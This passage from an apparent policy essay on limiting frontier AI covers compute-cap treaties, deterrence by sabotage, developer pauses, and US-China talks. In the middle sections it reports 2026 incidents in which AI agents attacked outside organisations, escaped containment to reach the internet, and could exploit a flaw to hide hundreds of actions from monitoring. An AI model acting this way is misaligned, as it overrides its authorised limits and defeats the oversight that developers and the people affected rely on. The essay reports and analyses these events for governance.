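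Members would have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At full speed, they would take two years to reach the upper limit, so a small secret cluster would not be much use. The same chips would reach the lower limit in about a week.

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would undo a limit on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Verification would rely on interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers, and inspections of suspicious sites. The inspections would need the consensus of an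 executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres. Each would also gather its own intelligence to check on the other.

Scher and colleagues admit that under the agreement the United States would lose its technological lead, every member would forgo useful AI and risk exposing secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also concede that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

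A government may be more willing to accept such limits if it knows how they will end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found that none of the comparable treaties, including the NPT, includes conditions under which its restrictions would become unnecessary. Finke suggests a five-year limit on computing power, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. These would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the members could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

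A member could also leave early, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre took that long, so the others would have time to respond if an outsider started to catch up. But Finke also puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so the notice period would take up more than half of that lead. A fixed end date also has a weakness, since companies could spend the five years preparing to race as soon as it arrived.

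| Proposal | What leading AI states give | What other members give | What members get |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chips for Peace* | Regulation of their own developers; a share of AI's benefits | Regulation of their own developers; no supply of key inputs to outsiders | A share of the benefits; fewer unregulated rivals |
| Belfield | Access to chips; oversight of their own developers | Certified regulation; monitoring | Advanced chips; assurance about other countries' training runs |
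| Scher and colleagues | New frontier models; the American lead; some secrets | Large training runs; unmonitored chip clusters | A lower risk of catastrophe; continued use of current AI |
| Finke | Training runs above the limit for five years or more | The same | A lower risk of catastrophe; a review and a right to leave |

Whether the stricter agreements are worth the lost revenue depends mostly on how dangerous a government thinks AI is. Let r be the amount by which an agreement lowers the chance of a catastrophe, D the damage a catastrophe would do, and G the income the government's country would give up. Joining is worthwhile if:

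r × D > G

For the agreement to be worthwhile, the damage it might prevent has to be at least ten times the lost income if it lowers the chance of that damage by 10 percentage points, and at least a thousand times if it lowers the chance by a tenth of a point. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent, which would justify an enormous sacrifice. A president who thinks the chance is tiny will see little reason to make it.

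An agreement can be designed to reduce G. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, companies could still sell their current models, so they would lose only the income from better ones. Under Finke's version, they might only have to wait for that income. Neither concession would satisfy investors who have already paid for data centres because they expect much better models. A country could also stay outside the agreement, benefit from the lower risk and keep its income, so Scher and colleagues would deny chips to non-members.

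Chips may therefore be enough to bring in most countries, but the United States and China would have to join out of fear. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), as reported by Hatz, argue that fear also brought the superpowers into nuclear arms control. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only after each superpower was vulnerable to the other. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an idea of what a stable situation would look like.

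### Threatening a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes that states restrain each other through threats where they lack an agreement. It adapts mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. In "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", each state knows that a rival could attack the data centres and other infrastructure it needs for AI. A government that expects such an attack if it tries to dominate the world with superintelligence may decide not to try.

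This would be a price effect, since the government would still want superintelligence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but here a state has to act before its rival finishes the project, as Israel did at Osirak, so it must know how far the rival has got. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show what AI is being trained inside. American intelligence missed Iraq's enrichment work while it was looking for another reactor, and a breakthrough in algorithms would be even harder to detect.

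Israel's raid on Osirak may have increased Iraq's desire for a bomb and driven the work into hiding. An attack on a data centre could do the same. It would also gain the attacker much less time than Israel gained if the owner can build a replacement in four months and has copies of the model's weights elsewhere. Replacing thousands of destroyed chips could take longer, especially for a country under export controls.

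Deterrence could also protect the AI projects that threats of attack are meant to stop. Hatz cites a suggestion by Baum and colleagues (2022) that governments could threaten to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure, which might let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. If both the United States and China made that threat, neither could easily attack the other's data centres. A government would then have to decide, probably with poor information and little time, whether its rival's AI was more dangerous than a war.

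A state could also blame a rival government for an attack that government did not order. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any government's approval. If they had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, Chinese officials could have mistaken the break-in for American sabotage.

Scher and colleagues would also let members disrupt a dangerous project, but only under an agreement that includes inspections, sanctions and a process for settling disputes. This is closer to how penalties worked in nuclear policy. Taiwan and South Korea could keep American protection if they complied, whereas a government facing only sabotage gets no such reward for stopping.

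### Developers' own reasons to hold back

Apart from accidents, a nuclear weapon stays under its owner's control. An AI system that escapes control may harm the company that built it before anyone else, by damaging the company's computers, leaking its secrets or attacking its customers. The company therefore has a reason to be cautious even if no government threatens it.

That reason can be too weak, because outsiders suffer much of the damage. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that another month of training is worth 20 to a company but carries a one-in-ten chance that the system will escape and do 500 of damage, of which the company bears 100. The company's expected loss is 10, so it carries on, although the total expected loss is 50. If courts made it pay for 300 of the damage, its expected loss would be 30 and it would stop. Courts, insurers and legislators could therefore strengthen the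 restraint without knowing exactly which models are dangerous.

Developers held back several times in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, after finding that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. At the end of that month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

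OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. The company resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Eleven days would use up roughly 6 per cent of that lead.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in the containment software. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company fixed these flaws and barred internet access before it resumed training. Meanwhile, the research groups METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of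 actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

The pauses are good evidence that developers do not want AI they cannot control, but not that they want less powerful AI, since OpenAI went back to training the same kind of models once it thought it could contain them. A government that wants a model for attacking computer networks would also prefer one that obeys, so better control would make such a model more attractive. It might also lead developers to move faster. Hatz describes work by Stafford and colleagues (2022) showing that safety investments can increase overall risk by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems.

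Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a larger sacrifice, because OpenAI gave up the income from a model it had already built. But it kept the model, and a company can use an unreleased model for its own research.

Some company leaders have asked for the whole industry to slow down. Finke notes that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed a model over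 safety and security concerns.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, and Altman promised to match that. Neither company promised to slow its training even if its rivals did not. Both may sincerely want to slow down but fear that another company would overtake them. Two neighbouring states can have the same problem if each would prefer not to have a bomb but fears that the other will build one. Inspections and treaties help states to solve this problem, but American companies cannot solve theirs alone, because Chinese developers are only months behind.

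### Weak rules and early norms

President Trump has mostly refused to help slow the companies down. On 29 September he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments, which Trump called "self-policing". The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and board oversight, but nobody can enforce these promises in court.

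After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies that signed the accord had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They would also "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

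Robichaud would not dismiss the accord for being weak. He describes the early NPT as "more signal than barrier", since France, China and several states with weapons programmes were outside it. Governments strengthened the rules over three decades, after shocks such as India's test and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. The accord could develop the same way. Auditors will learn what to look for, and Congress could later require what the companies now do voluntarily.

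But nuclear inspectors had a clearer task, because they knew which materials a bomb needed and which plants could make them. Experts still disagree about which AI activities are unsafe. The companies apparently set their own internal standards, so an auditor may confirm that a company followed its rules without learning whether those rules are adequate. Three decades would also be far too long to wait, given how quickly models improve.

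Robichaud thinks norms could also form. He wants norms against deploying AI that people could easily misuse or that could escape human control, without a ban on all further development. He wrote before the incidents of 2026 and suggested that the concerns company leaders were already expressing could be a start.

He also cautions that the nuclear taboo followed the suffering at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The AI incidents of 2026 were visible, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but most people have not suffered from these incidents. A flaw in a data-compression tool is unlikely to change public feeling the way photographs of a destroyed city did. If a strong norm forms only after a comparable disaster, it will be too late to prevent that disaster.

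Prestige currently encourages AI development. Barnhart (2022), whose work Hatz reviews, found that prestige helped drive the US-Soviet space race and may do the same in AI. Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and created a Super Intelligence Force to ensure that the United States leads the world in it. Nuclear tests lost their prestige as the NPT gained members, but those members had little commercial reason to want a bomb.

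### The American and Chinese dialogue

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times (2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

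Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes fuller wording, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese state news agency reported a more general remark by Xi that the two countries should keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the two leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails", and that Trump did not elaborate on what he meant by superintelligence.

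Both governments give up little by making these commitments, because a leader who wants AI for war still wants to decide when it attacks. The commitments do not limit how capable a model may become. The closest nuclear precedent is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, five years before the NPT opened for signature. A similar warning channel for AI could keep one side from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack by the other, though it would not reduce anyone's demand for weapons.

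Further limits seem unlikely under Trump. At the same gathering in Shenzhen, he said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. He called AI almost entirely positive but said people needed to be careful with its negative side. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Xi's position also serves his own interests, since a slower race would help China, which is behind.

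Chips remain the main American inducement and the main source of friction. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the November rule on advanced chips. Bessent said that the United States would keep restricting sales to China. According to HeadTopics, Trump has suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a few years, when newer ones have overtaken them. If Chinese companies can make good enough chips by then, an offer of American ones will do little to bring China into an agreement.
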